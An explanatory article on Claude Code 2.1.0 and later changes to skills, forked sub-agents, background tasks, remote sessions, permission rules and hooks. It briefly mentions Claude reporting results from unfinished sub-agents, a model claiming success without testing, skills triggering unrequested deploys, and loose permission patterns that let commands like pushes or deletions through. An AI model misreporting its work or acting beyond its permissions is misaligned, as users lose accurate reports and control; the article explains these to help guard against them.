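BeyondMachines reports that users had already found a similar source map in an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, the month of its first public release. By Cherny's account, Claude still had trouble writing shell commands correctly at around that time. So Anthropic was apparently capable of a mistake like the March error before its AI could have written most of the program.

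## Skills and hot reloading

The first of the 109 changelog entries for version 2.1.0 is hot reloading for skills, which lets a user create or edit a skill while Claude Code is running and use it at once. Earlier versions needed a restart. How much hot reloading helps depends on which part of a skill has changed, because the parts reach the model at different times.

### What a skill contains

The SKILL.md file in a skill's folder begins with frontmatter, a block of settings between two lines of three hyphens, and continues with instructions in ordinary text. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format for all the agents that use it, requires two settings, a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions can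 take any form.

A short skill that guards against errors like the one on launch day could look like this:

```
---
name: check-changelog
description: Checks a changelog before publication. Use when the user
  wants to publish release notes or asks if CHANGELOG.md is ready.
---

Read CHANGELOG.md and look at every version heading.

1. Check that the versions run from newest to oldest.
2. Report any version that appears twice.
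3. If you find a problem, read references/headings.md for the rules.

Do not edit the changelog. List the problems and stop.
```

The folder's location determines who can use the skill. Project skills are stored in `.claude/skills` inside the project, while personal skills, which apply to all of a user's projects, are in `~/.claude/skills` in the user's home folder. A company can also install skills for all its employees. If skills share a name, the company's version overrides the personal one, which overrides the project's.

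A skill folder can hold further files, such as the rules in `references/headings.md`, templates to fill in, or scripts for the agent to run.

Claude Code is more lenient than the specification. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, it uses the folder's name if the frontmatter has no name, and the first paragraph of the instructions if the frontmatter has no description.

### Loading in stages

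At the start of a session, the harness normally gives the model only the name and description of each skill. When a request matches a description, the model makes a tool call for that skill, and the harness adds the full text of SKILL.md to the conversation. The model reads the skill's other files only if it needs them. In the example, it would not open `references/headings.md` if the changelog had no problems. It can also run a script without reading it, so only the output takes up space in the conversation.

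Agent Skills puts the name and description at about 100 tokens per skill and recommends keeping the full text under 5,000. For a user with twenty skills and the 200,000-token context window of Opus 4.5, the cost is roughly as follows, if each skill is as long as recommended:

| In the context window | Tokens | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty names and descriptions | 2,000 | 1% |
| The same, plus the full text of one skill | 7,000 | 3.5% |
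| The same, plus the full text of all twenty | 102,000 | 51% |

The harness sends all this again on every pass through the agent loop. Over four passes, the names and descriptions add 8,000 input tokens, which cost 4 cents at Opus 4.5's price of $5 per million. Sending the full text of all twenty skills instead would cost about $2 over four passes, before any discount for repeated text.

The figure of 100 tokens assumes short descriptions. Since 5 February 2026, Anthropic has limited the whole list of skills to 2% of the context window, or roughly 4,000 tokens for Opus 4.5, which is enough for forty skills of 100 tokens each. But a description of 1,024 characters takes about 250 tokens, at the usual four characters per token, so sixteen would reach the limit. Claude Code shortens descriptions that don't fit, so Anthropic advises authors to put the most important use first.

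Version 2.1.0 also made it easier to see how much context skills use. The `/context` command, which shows what is taking up the context window, gained a separate category for skills. The release also corrected the command's estimates for skills to count only the frontmatter. In early September, Anthropic added `/skill-doctor`, which shows how much context each skill uses.

The disadvantage of loading skills in stages is that the model has to decide whether to read a skill based on a description of a sentence or two. Agent Skills gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. A model might not connect that with a request to fill in a tax form, and then it wouldn't read the skill's instructions, however good they were.

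### Editing a skill while Claude Code runs

VentureBeat's *Claude Code 2.1.0 arrives with smoother workflows and smarter agents* presents hot reloading as a way for developers to improve a skill in real time. Before 2.1.0, they had to restart Claude Code after each edit. They could then resume the old conversation, but Claude Code did not always find skills properly in resumed sessions. Version 2.1.0 also fixed this fault, according to another entry for the release, which the Japanese walkthrough reproduces.

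With hot reloading, a user could develop the changelog skill like this:

1. The user saves the SKILL.md file above during a session. Claude Code detects the new file and makes the skill available.
2. The user asks, "Can I publish the changelog?" The model connects this with the description and requests the skill, and the harness adds the full text to the conversation.
3. The model reads the changelog and reports no problems, although the newest heading is `2.1.0 (2026-01-07)`. It has followed the instructions correctly, since the versions are in order and none appears twice.
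4. The user adds a line to SKILL.md: "Report any heading that contains anything besides a version number."
5. The user types `/check-changelog`. The harness adds the new text to the conversation, and this time the model reports the date.

The fifth step is weaker evidence than it looks. By then the conversation contains both versions of the instructions, the model's first answer, and perhaps a remark from the user about the date. That remark, rather than the new line, could have led the model to find the error.

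Anthropic recommends testing a skill in a fresh session, once with the skill and once without it, because context left over from writing the skill can hide gaps in its instructions. Anthropic's skill-creator plugin avoids the need for a new session by giving each test case to a sub-agent, which starts with an empty context window. The plugin can also compare two versions of a skill without revealing which is which.

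Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude Code watches the skill folders for changes, but doesn't explain how. Programs usually do this either by getting notifications from the operating system or by checking the files at intervals. Claude Code apparently selects the folders to watch when a session starts, because a user who creates the top-level `skills` folder during a session has to restart Claude Code before it watches that folder. This mostly affects people writing their first skill, who may well have heard that they no longer need to restart.

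In late May, Anthropic (2026) added the command `/reload-skills`, which makes Claude Code search the skill folders again. A hook that runs at the start of a session can trigger the same search. A company could use such a hook to download its latest skills and make them available in that session instead of the next one.

Claude Code already had a similar feature for its settings. Anthropic says changes to a settings file have taken effect without a restart since August 2025.

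### When the old version stays in use

The changelog describes new and edited skills as "immediately available", which means Claude Code uses the new text the next time someone starts the skill. It does not replace text already in the conversation.

Anthropic explains that once a skill starts, its text stays in the conversation until the session ends. Claude Code does not read the file again on later turns. If the user corrects a skill during a long task, the model keeps following the old instructions until the user or the model starts the skill again. Even then, the old copy remains above the new one, and the model has to choose which to follow.

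Starting a skill twice used to add a second full copy of its text even if nothing had changed. Since version 2.1.202, Claude Code has compared the two texts and added only a short note if they are identical. A skill's text can change without an edit, however, because SKILL.md can contain commands that Claude Code runs before passing the text to the model, such as one that lists the latest code changes. If the output is different the second time, Claude Code adds the whole text again.

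Claude Code can also restore old instructions when the context window fills up and it replaces older messages with a summary. It puts back each skill the session has used, in the version that was last used, so any later edits are probably missing. It keeps the first 5,000 tokens of each skill and 25,000 in total, starting with the skill used last. Five long skills reach that limit, and any older ones are dropped.

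The `/clear` command empties the conversation and should remove old skill text with it. Until version 2.1.63 fixed the problem, a bug could leave outdated skills in use after `/clear`, presumably because Claude Code kept a copy outside the conversation.

The model reads a skill's supporting files from disk when it needs them, and runs scripts from there too, so an edit to `references/headings.md` would apply the next time the model opened the file. Hot reloading matters for SKILL.md because Claude Code loads part of that file in advance.

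Skills inside plugins are harder to update. A skill folder can also be a plugin with its own hooks, sub-agents and MCP servers, but Claude Code automatically detects changes only to the text of SKILL.md. Changes to the other parts take effect only when the user types `/reload-plugins`. If an author adds a safety check as a hook and edits the instructions to rely on it, the new instructions run without the check until the author reloads the plugin. Anthropic's list of folders that Claude Code watches does not include the skill folders of ordinary installed plugins.

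Claude Code can run without its terminal interface. Hot reloading makes little difference when a script sends one request and saves the answer, because the next run starts a new session. It matters more when another program keeps a session open for hours. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic made sessions without an interface reload mods (add-ons that can make their own tool calls) in `.claude/skills` when their files change. The changelog entry does not mention ordinary skills, so it is unclear whether those sessions already reloaded them.

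Two other changes that month reduced the number of skills that load automatically. Since January, Claude Code had been able to find skills in a subfolder when the model worked on files there, which is useful in a large project where each part has its own procedures. From 6 November, users who run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the commands can reach, have had to start Claude Code in that subfolder or move the session there to get its skills. From 9 November, Claude Code has also ignored skill folders inside `~/.claude/plugins` when the model works on files there. Anthropic gives no reason in the entries, but both changes make Claude Code less likely to load instructions from a folder just because the model opened a file in it.

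### Other ways to change what an agent does

Editing a skill changes a text file that the model may read. It does not train the model, though Anthropic's description of a skill as something that "teaches" an agent a task could suggest that it does. Training changes the numbers inside the neural network, which affects everything the model does afterwards. If the user deletes the skill file and starts a new session, the same model no longer has the instructions.

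CLAUDE.md is closer to a skill, but the harness sends CLAUDE.md with every request and adds a skill's full text only after the skill starts. A rule such as "never edit the files in this folder" belongs in CLAUDE.md, because the model could break it during any task. Anthropic recommends moving a section of CLAUDE.md into a skill once it has grown from a fact into a procedure. Otherwise, a procedure such as the twelve steps for publishing a release would take up space in every request, even one to fix a spelling mistake.

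Version 2.1.0 also added support for `list_changed`, a notification in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server sends it when its list of tools, saved prompts or data sources changes, and Claude Code can then fetch the new list. For example, a database server might offer a tool for editing records only after the user has logged in. Without the notification, Claude Code would not get the new tool until it reconnected to the server.

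Hot reloading and `list_changed` both keep a running session up to date. Claude Code checks for changes to skill files itself, but it relies on the MCP server to announce a new tool. Claude Code's support for `list_changed` therefore has no effect unless the server's developer has implemented the notification. According to the Japanese walkthrough, users were unlikely to notice `list_changed` often in daily use.

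### Who decides when a skill runs

Version 2.1.0 added skills to the slash menu, the list that appears when a user types `/`. This made it easier for users to start a skill themselves instead of waiting for the model to choose it. Claude Code also began to suggest recently and frequently used skills first. It showed a skill's tool calls as they happened, so a user testing a skill could spot a wrong command before the skill finished. Other new settings let skill authors run a skill in a separate sub-agent or attach hooks to it.

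The setting `user-invocable: false` keeps a skill out of the menu. Anthropic's example is a skill that explains how an old computer system works. The model should read it when working on that system, but a user would have no reason to run it as a command.

Two days after 2.1.0, version 2.1.3 merged slash commands with skills. A user can create the command `/deploy` either with a skill in the folder `.claude/skills/deploy` or, as before, with a file `deploy.md` in `.claude/commands`. If both exist, Claude Code uses the skill. Anthropic called this a simplification "with no change in behavior", but turning an old command into a skill carries a risk. By default the model can start a skill by itself, so it could deploy a program without being asked because the code looks finished.

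Some users complained that they could not control when skills fired. The setting that 2.1.0 introduced did not help with this, since it restricted the user's choice and left the model's alone. The setting they needed was `disable-model-invocation: true`, which is not among the 109 entries. The current documentation describes the two settings like this:

| Setting | Can the user start the skill from the menu? | Can the model start it? | Is the description always in context? |
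|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `user-invocable: false` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `disable-model-invocation: true` | Yes | No | No |

If the model tries to start a skill that has the last setting, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way. The setting also saves tokens, because the model does not need a description of a skill it cannot start.

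The opposite problem, a skill that fails to start when it should, is harder to solve because no setting can guarantee that the model will recognise every suitable request. The user can type the command, but has to remember that the skill exists. Even when a skill starts, the model may not follow it. According to the Japanese walkthrough, models often ignore instructions in skills and commands, even explicit ones to run a particular program. Its author was more enthusiastic about the new hooks, because the harness runs them whatever the model decides.

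On 23 January, Anthropic stopped requiring the user's approval before the model used a skill with no extra permissions or hooks. This spared users a tedious prompt, but also removed a chance to stop a skill the model had chosen by mistake. Individual tool calls still had to pass the usual permission checks.

Later versions gave users more control over when skills run. An author can now limit automatic loading to certain files, so that a skill for database code does not start while the model edits a web page. Users can hide a skill from the model in their own settings, so they don't have to edit a shared project's skill for everyone. Before version 2.1.215, the model could start Anthropic's own `/verify` and `/code-review` skills, which run long checks of the user's code. Now only the user can start them, and Anthropic says this lets users control when they spend time and tokens.

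Authors still depend largely on the description to get the model to start a skill at the right time, if the skill is one the model may start. The skill-creator plugin can write test requests that should and should not start the skill, count how often the model gets them right, and suggest a better description. A good score does not guarantee that the model will recognise requests that users word differently.

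### From Anthropic's format to a shared standard

Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code, which was good at general tasks but often did not know a business's procedures. Within weeks of the launch of skills in October 2025, developers had published thousands of them on GitHub and written software to use them in other agents, including OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic then published the format as an open standard in December. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms have since adopted it, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

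The format spread easily partly because other companies could support it with little work. Any agent that can read text files can do most of what a skill requires. Developers did not have to connect to an Anthropic service or use a Claude model.

Anthropic also reports that people have published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. In *Agent Skills*, a post for the foundation that now hosts the format, Jones traces the same figures to skills.sh, a popular public registry. The figures exclude skills that companies share only internally. They also count installations, and someone can install a skill without using it. The average is about 280 installations per skill, though a few popular skills probably account for many of the installations.

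A common format means a team doesn't have to rewrite its instructions when an engineer prefers Codex to Claude. According to Jones, engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of skills for jobs such as reviewing code and responding to system failures, and use them with at least four different agents.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic transferred the Agent Skills standard, including its name, logo, GitHub organisation and website, to the Agentic AI Foundation. This foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic had founded the Agentic AI Foundation with Block and OpenAI in December 2025 and had already given it the Model Context Protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) confirmed the transfer the same day, along with three other new projects, from OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba.

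Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. This should make it harder for one company to change the format to suit its own product, but Anthropic keeps some influence because one of the two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, works there.

The standard defines six frontmatter settings, which do not include Claude Code's `user-invocable` or `disable-model-invocation`. Other agents may therefore let the model start a skill that its author, writing for Claude Code, reserved for the user. The standard also does not require agents to detect edited files during a session, so each company can decide whether to offer hot reloading.

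Even Anthropic's own products differ in which frontmatter settings they accept. Anthropic warns that uploading a skill to the Claude website fails with an error if the frontmatter contains any setting outside the six in the standard. The check-changelog skill would upload without this error because it uses only a name and a description.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* that the specification had no version number until the transfer. A company could advertise support for Agent Skills without making clear which version its product followed. Anthropic has proposed numbered releases, a formal process for suggesting changes, and security advice for people who write or install skills.

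## Separate contexts, background tasks and remote sessions

Version 2.1.0 added the setting `context: fork`, which lets skill authors run a skill in a sub-agent. This keeps the skill's instructions, and everything the model reads while following them, out of the main conversation. The release also made it easier to leave agents and commands running in the background and added two commands for sessions on Anthropic's servers.

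### What goes wrong in a long conversation

After an hour of work, a conversation may contain three versions of the same file, the output of tests that have since passed and a plan the user rejected. On each pass through the agent loop, the model has to work out which parts still apply.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends a sub-agent when a side task would flood the conversation with search results, logs or file contents that nobody will need again. It doesn't measure how much this clutter harms the model's work. It is more certain that the user pays to resend the old text and that, once the context window fills up, the summary that replaces a long log might keep an error but omit the line that explains it.

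With a sub-agent, the log goes into a separate context window. If that window fills up too, Claude Code summarises the sub-agent's conversation and leaves the main one unchanged.

Some coding agents do not use sub-agents. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses. Of these, Aider uses a single agent by design, while Claude Code is at the other extreme, with sub-agents that can start their own sub-agents.

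### Running a skill with `context: fork`

A skill that looks for the cause of a server failure could look like this:

```
---
name: analyse-log
description: Finds the cause of errors in a server log. Use when the
  user asks why the server failed.
context: fork
agent: Explore
---

Read the log file $ARGUMENTS.

1. List each type of error and when it first appeared.
2. Find the event that most likely caused the first error.
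3. Report in at most 350 words and quote the lines that matter.
```

If the user types `/analyse-log logs/server.log`, the following happens:

1. Claude Code puts the file name in place of `$ARGUMENTS`. If the skill contains commands to run in advance, it runs them and inserts their output.
2. It starts a sub-agent with a new context window. The `agent` setting determines the sub-agent's standing instructions, tools and model.
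3. It gives the sub-agent the text of the skill as its task.
4. The sub-agent goes through its own agent loop, reading the log and searching it.
5. Its final report goes into the main conversation. The log and the tool calls do not.

Normally, when the main agent starts a sub-agent, the model writes the task and can include whatever seems relevant from the conversation. With `context: fork`, the skill's author writes the task in advance. The sub-agent's instructions are therefore more predictable, but they don't include anything the user said in the conversation unless someone adds it after the command's name.

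The `agent` setting can name a built-in sub-agent or one that the user has defined. Without it, Claude Code uses the built-in general-purpose agent. Anthropic documents these differences between that agent and Explore, which specialises in searching code:

| | General-purpose | Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the skill's text | Yes | Yes |
| Receives the main CLAUDE.md files at the start | Yes | No |
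| Receives a summary of recent code changes | Yes | No |
| Sees the earlier conversation | No | No |
| Sees files the main agent has already read | Only by reading them again | Only by reading them again |
| Can edit files | Yes | No |

Forked skills protect the conversation from unintended side effects, but not the user's files. A general-purpose sub-agent starts in the same folder as the main agent and can change the same code, so VentureBeat's statement that forked skills prevent unintended side effects and make it safer to test new logic is true only of the conversation. To protect the files as well, a skill's author can choose a read-only agent such as Explore, or define a sub-agent that works in a separate copy of the project.

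### An example with numbers

Suppose the main conversation already holds 40,000 tokens, the log is 60,000 tokens long and the report is 500. After the report, the user continues for twenty more passes through the agent loop. These numbers are invented but plausible for an afternoon's work. The table leaves out the text of the skill, which is short.

| | In the main conversation | Forked |
|---|---|---|
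| Main conversation before the skill | 40,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens |
| Added by the log | 60,000 | 0 |
| Added by the report | 500 | 500 |
| Main conversation afterwards | 100,500 | 40,500 |
| Share of Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window | 50% | 20% |
| Log tokens resent over twenty passes | 1,200,000 | 0 |

If the user analysed three such logs, the unforked conversation would reach 221,500 tokens and no longer fit in the window, while the forked one would reach 41,500.

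The saving in money is much smaller. The user still pays for the sub-agent to read the log, and also for its own standing instructions, which might take another 5,000 tokens. The resent text is also cheap because of prompt caching, in which Anthropic stores text that a model has recently processed and charges less to use it again. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and only $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

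At those prices, reading the log costs 48 cents and writing the report costs 2 cents, whichever agent does it. In the main conversation, resending the log twenty times adds 24 cents, for a total of 74 cents. With the fork, starting the sub-agent and passing on its report add about 5 cents, for a total of 55. The fork therefore removes more than 99% of what the skill would have added to the conversation but only about a quarter of the cost. It pays for itself after about four passes. (This leaves out any charge for storing text in the cache.)

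But the cache expires after a while. If the user returns to the unforked conversation after lunch, the next pass may have to process the log again at full price, for another 48 cents.

Claude Code 2.1.0, which introduced forked skills, also fixed the on-screen token counter. Earlier versions did not correctly add up the tokens that sub-agents used while they worked, so users could easily have underestimated the cost of running them.

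### Other features called fork

The name `context: fork` is confusing, because to programmers a fork usually means a copy that starts with everything the original had. A skill with this setting starts without the conversation. Claude Code also has two features that do copy the conversation:

| Feature | What the new agent starts with | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| `context: fork` in a skill | The skill's text and the chosen agent's instructions | The main conversation |
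| `/subtask` | A copy of the whole conversation | The main conversation |
| `/fork` | A copy of the whole conversation | A separate session, which the user checks |

The `/fork` command has changed more than once. In March 2026 it copied a conversation so that the user could take the copy in another direction. By version 2.1.161 it started a sub-agent with a copy of the conversation. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates*, reports that on 16 July Anthropic changed `/fork` to copy the conversation into an independent background session and moved the sub-agent version to a new command, `/subtask`. Instructions for `/fork` from the spring may therefore no longer work as described.

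People who study the source code of agents also use "context forking" to mean copying a parent agent's state, which is nearly the opposite of what the skill setting does. According to brewpirate's *How Subagents Work*, an unofficial guide, when Claude Code makes such a copy, the new agent gets exactly the same tools and model as its parent. This keeps the start of its first request identical to the parent's, so the request can use the parent's cache.

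Copying a conversation can therefore be cheaper than starting a new one. In the example above, the 40,000 tokens of conversation would cost less than a cent to read from the cache, while 5,000 tokens of new instructions would cost 4 cents. But the copied agent also receives the outdated files and rejected plans, and it resends them on every pass.

### When a fork hurts

A forked skill works badly when it depends on something the user said earlier. Suppose the user mentions that the timeouts in the log are harmless because the database was under maintenance, and then runs `/analyse-log`. The sub-agent doesn't receive this remark and may well report the timeouts as the cause. The user could add the remark after the file name, since all the text after the command replaces `$ARGUMENTS`. If there is too much to repeat, `/subtask` or an unforked skill is a better choice.

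The sub-agent can also miss rules that the main agent receives, because Explore doesn't normally load the project's main CLAUDE.md. If that file contains a rule to ignore a certain folder, the author has to repeat it in the skill. A skill that contains only guidelines, such as how to name functions, shouldn't use the setting. Anthropic warns that the sub-agent would receive the guidelines without a task and return nothing useful.

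Follow-up questions are another weakness. If the user asks what happened just before the second error, the main agent has only the 500-token report. It may be able to resume the sub-agent, which still has the log in its context window. But according to Anthropic, Explore can finish without giving the main agent the ID needed to resume it. A new sub-agent then has to read the log again, for another 48 cents. A skill that invites follow-up questions should therefore use the general-purpose agent or a custom one.

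Sub-agents also cannot use the tool that lets the main agent ask the user a multiple-choice question, so they are a poor fit for work that requires frequent decisions. They suit jobs that require a lot of reading but only a short report. The check-changelog skill from the previous section might be one, since Anthropic's changelog had reached 149 KB, or roughly 37,000 tokens, by March.

### Background work in 2.1.0

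A fork keeps material out of the conversation, but in January the user still had to wait for it to finish. Background work removes the need to wait. Since 2.1.0, pressing Ctrl+B once has moved every running command and agent to the background, so the user can continue the conversation. *【2026/1/8最新アプデ】Claude Code 2.1.0の重要変更点を触ってみた*, the Japanese walkthrough, gives the example of a development server, a program that runs for as long as someone is working on a website. The user starts it with `!npm run dev`, then presses Ctrl+B.

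Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests the same shortcut when a sub-agent takes a long time. The sub-agent's result appears in the conversation when it finishes, and `/tasks` lists whatever is still running.

A background task with a lot of output could also exceed the context window and cause an error. Version 2.1.0 fixed this by cutting the output to 30,000 characters, or about 7,500 tokens, and adding the path of a file that contains all of it. The model can then search the file, although it may miss something important if it doesn't. Until version 2.1.71, in March, a bug left the path of the output file out of messages from finished background agents. Anthropic notes that this made it hard for the main agent to recover the results after Claude Code had summarised the conversation.

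The release also fixed a bug where a sub-agent sometimes failed to use the main conversation's model even though its settings did not specify another. A user who had selected Opus for a difficult problem could have received part of the answer from a weaker model without noticing.

Some built-in agents used a different model on purpose. The walkthrough lists Explore with Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, and the general-purpose agent with Sonnet. In January, forking the log skill into Explore would also have made each token cheaper, but it might have made the analysis worse. Anthropic has since moved both agents to the main conversation's model, though on Anthropic's own service Explore can't use a model more expensive than Opus. Users who prefer the old setup can define their own agent called Explore and set it to Haiku.

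### Background by default

Since version 2.1.198, released in the week of 29 June 2026, sub-agents have run in the background by default. Before then, the model chose case by case whether to wait for them. Anthropic said the change lets Claude keep working while sub-agents run, then pick up their results later. Forked skills have also run in the background by default since version 2.1.218, but a skill's author can still make Claude Code wait by adding `background: false`.

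In August, another change let the main agent start copies of the conversation on its own. Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026) explains that this saves the user from repeating the context for a side task. While this feature is on, sub-agents that Claude starts from the main conversation in an interactive session run in the background. A user who wants Claude to wait for a sub-agent to finish has to turn the feature off.

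Running agents this way created problems that barely exist when the main agent simply waits:

- **Approvals.** Before version 2.1.186, Claude Code automatically refused any tool call from a background sub-agent that needed the user's approval. The request now appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name. (Since 2.1.0, sub-agents have been able to try another approach after a refusal.)
- **Unfinished work.** Before version 2.1.211, Claude sometimes reported results from a background sub-agent that was still running. It now waits for a message that the sub-agent has finished.
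- **Undoing edits.** The command `/rewind` does not reverse changes made by a forked skill in the background, so the user has to undo them with Git, the program that keeps a project's history.
- **Missing tools.** A forked skill has fewer tools in the background than when Claude Code waits for it. If it needs one of the missing tools, its author has to set `background: false`.

Several sub-agents can work at once, and Anthropic warns that this multiplies token use. Their changes can also conflict if they edit the same files. Claude Code can give each sub-agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the project. The built-in skill `/batch` uses worktrees to divide one large change among 5 to 30 sub-agents.

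By default, Claude Code now refuses to start another sub-agent while 20 are running, though 20 at a time could still use up a large budget overnight. A sub-agent can start others, up to three layers below the main conversation; in July the limit was five. Ishikawa also reported a July limit on sub-agents per session, meant to stop runaway loops. Anthropic seems to have dropped it, since the current documentation sets no limit on the total per session.

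### Moving a session from the web to the terminal

Claude Code on the web runs each session on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a server, so a background task can continue after the user shuts their laptop. Version 2.1.0 added two commands, `/teleport` and `/remote-env`, to the terminal program for these remote sessions.

`/teleport` brings a session from claude.ai/code to the terminal. The user picks a session from a list, and Claude Code checks four things:

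- The terminal is in a copy of the same project.
- The project has no unsaved changes, in the sense of edits that the user has not committed. If it does, Claude Code offers to set them aside.
- The remote session has uploaded its branch, the line of commits that contains its work.
- The user is signed in to the same Claude account.

It then downloads the branch and loads the full conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* explains that the terminal gets its own copy, so new work there does not appear in the web session. A user who continues the session in both places ends up with two different versions.

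According to the current documentation, the terminal program cannot send an existing session to the web, although the desktop app can. This contradicts VentureBeat, which wrote that developers could move work seamlessly between the terminal and the web, and MaK, whose summary of the release described the command as moving a session to the web. The terminal program can start a new remote session with `claude --cloud` and a description of the task.

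Like a forked skill, the new session starts without the earlier conversation. It normally copies the project from GitHub, so it also lacks any commits the user hasn't uploaded. Anthropic suggests working out a plan in the terminal, saving it as a file in the project, uploading it and telling the remote session to carry it out.

`/remote-env` sets the default environment for remote sessions that the user later starts from the terminal. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that the command does not configure a session that is already running. An environment is a saved configuration that specifies which websites a session can reach, which variables it has and which setup commands it runs first. Users create and edit environments on the website.

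A remote session gets the skills, hooks and CLAUDE.md file stored in the project, but not the ones in the user's home folder. If analyse-log were a personal skill, a remote session would not have it unless the user added it to the project or enabled it on the Claude website.

Remote sessions are still a research preview. Pro, Max and Team subscribers and Enterprise users with certain seats can use them. API users who pay by the token need to sign in with a subscription first, and customers who get Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services cannot use `/teleport`.

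It is less clear whether `/teleport` worked on launch day. The changelog lists both `/teleport` and `/remote-env` under 2.1.0, but the Japanese walkthrough reports finding only `/remote-env`. That is expected on the web, because `/teleport` has worked inside remote sessions only since version 2.1.223. Its absence from the terminal is harder to explain. Anthropic may have released the command gradually, or the account used for the walkthrough may not have had access.

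HackerNoon's early guide, *claude code launches teleport workflow start anywhere continue everywhere*, describes the teleport command as working but does not show what was available to users on 7 January. The command was in use by March at the latest, when version 2.1.70 fixed how teleported sessions appeared in VS Code.

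## Permission rules and hooks

An agent that works in the background or on a server saves little time if it stops for approval every few minutes. Permission rules and hooks determine when Claude Code stops. Version 2.1.0 changed both and also removed some interruptions.

### Allow, ask and deny

Users keep permission rules in a settings file, in three lists: allow, ask and deny. Most rules name a tool and a pattern. The tool for shell commands is Bash, so `Bash(npm test)` covers the command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests.

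A small set of rules could look like this:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm *)", "Bash(git * main)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(npm publish *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

The asterisk stands for any text. Claude Code checks the deny list first, then the ask list, then the allow list, and the first match decides:

- `npm test` matches only an allow rule, so it runs.
- `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, matches an allow rule and an ask rule, so Claude Code asks.
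- `git push origin main`, which uploads commits to the project's shared main branch, matches an allow rule and a deny rule, so Claude Code blocks it.
- `make`, which builds a program, matches nothing, so Claude Code asks.
- `ls`, which lists files, also matches nothing, but it runs because Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that only read.

A more specific rule does not take priority over a general one. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `aws *` blocks every command for Amazon's cloud service, and an allow rule for the harmless `aws s3 ls` cannot make an exception. To permit that command, the user has to write narrower deny rules.

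The same order applies across settings files. If a project's shared settings deny a command, a programmer's personal settings cannot allow it. The main exception, added after 2.1.0, is that a mod (an add-on that runs inside Claude Code) can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the computer has no company-managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login.

One line can contain several commands joined by operators such as `&&`. Claude Code splits the line and checks each command. Every command needs permission, and one forbidden command blocks the whole line, so `npm test && git push` would not run under these rules.

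### Where the asterisk can go

The older prefix form, `Bash(git log:*)`, covers any command that begins with `git log`. Version 2.1.0 allowed an asterisk at any position, and its changelog entry gave three examples: `Bash(npm *)`, `Bash(* install)` and `Bash(git * main)`. According to the matching rules in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, they cover these ordinary commands:

| Command | `npm *` | `* install` | `git * main` | `git log:*` |
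|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `npm install` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `npm install lodash` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `npm publish` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `make install` | No | Yes | No | No |
| `git log --oneline` | No | No | No | Yes |
| `git log --oneline main` | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| `git merge main` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `git push origin main` | No | No | Yes | No |
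| `git branch -D main` | No | No | Yes | No |

Some of these matches would surprise the person who wrote the rule. Allowing `npm *` so that the agent can run tests also lets it publish the package. Allowing `git * main` so that the agent can compare its work with the main branch also lets it push to that branch, or delete the local copy of the branch with the last command in the table.

The pattern `* install` is both too broad and too narrow. It covers `make install`, which often copies programs into system folders, but not `npm install lodash`, because that command ends with a package name. *【2026/1/8最新アプデ】Claude Code 2.1.0の重要変更点を触ってみた*, the Japanese walkthrough of the release, uses the pattern as an ask rule, which would miss most installations of a named package. Those are probably the ones a user would want to check.

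The worst example is `Bash(*-h*)`, which both VentureBeat and MaK used to illustrate the new feature. It is presumably meant to allow requests for help text, which many programs display when given the option `-h`. But it matches any command that contains `-h`, including `rm -r old-homepage`, which deletes a folder.

The prefix form avoids most of these problems because the first words of a command usually determine what it does. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation still included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample configuration, but by November Claude Code displayed a warning at startup if an allow list contained a rule like it. The asterisk matches every git operation, as well as options that can make git start other programs. Such a broad rule does much less harm in a deny or ask list, where an unintended match only leads to a prompt or a blocked command.

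A more basic limitation of rules is that they compare text. The same action can usually be written in several ways, and a pattern for one will not match all the others. Anthropic therefore describes patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments as fragile. For limits that must hold, it recommends the sandbox, which applies them however the model writes the command.

### What a hook can do

A hook can run any program the user writes, so it can check things that no text pattern could. Version 2.1.0 mainly concerned three kinds:

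- **PreToolUse** hooks run before a tool call. They can block it, require approval, skip the usual prompt or change the call.
- **PostToolUse** hooks run after a tool call. They cannot undo it, but they can tidy the format of a file the model has just edited.
- **Stop** hooks run when the model finishes responding, and can send it back to work.

In the auth.ts example, if the model reports success without testing its edit, a Stop hook could run the tests and return any failures to the model. To prevent an endless loop, Claude Code overrides a Stop hook that has blocked eight times in a row with no tool call in between.

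Before 2.1.0, users defined hooks in settings files or plugins. The release let authors put them in the frontmatter of sub-agents, skills and slash commands, so that a check comes with the instructions that need it. For example, the check-changelog skill described earlier contains the instruction "Do not edit the changelog." Its author could enforce this by adding a hook to the frontmatter:

```
hooks:
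  PreToolUse:
    - matcher: "Edit|Write"
      hooks:
        - type: command
          command: "./scripts/protect-changelog.sh"
```

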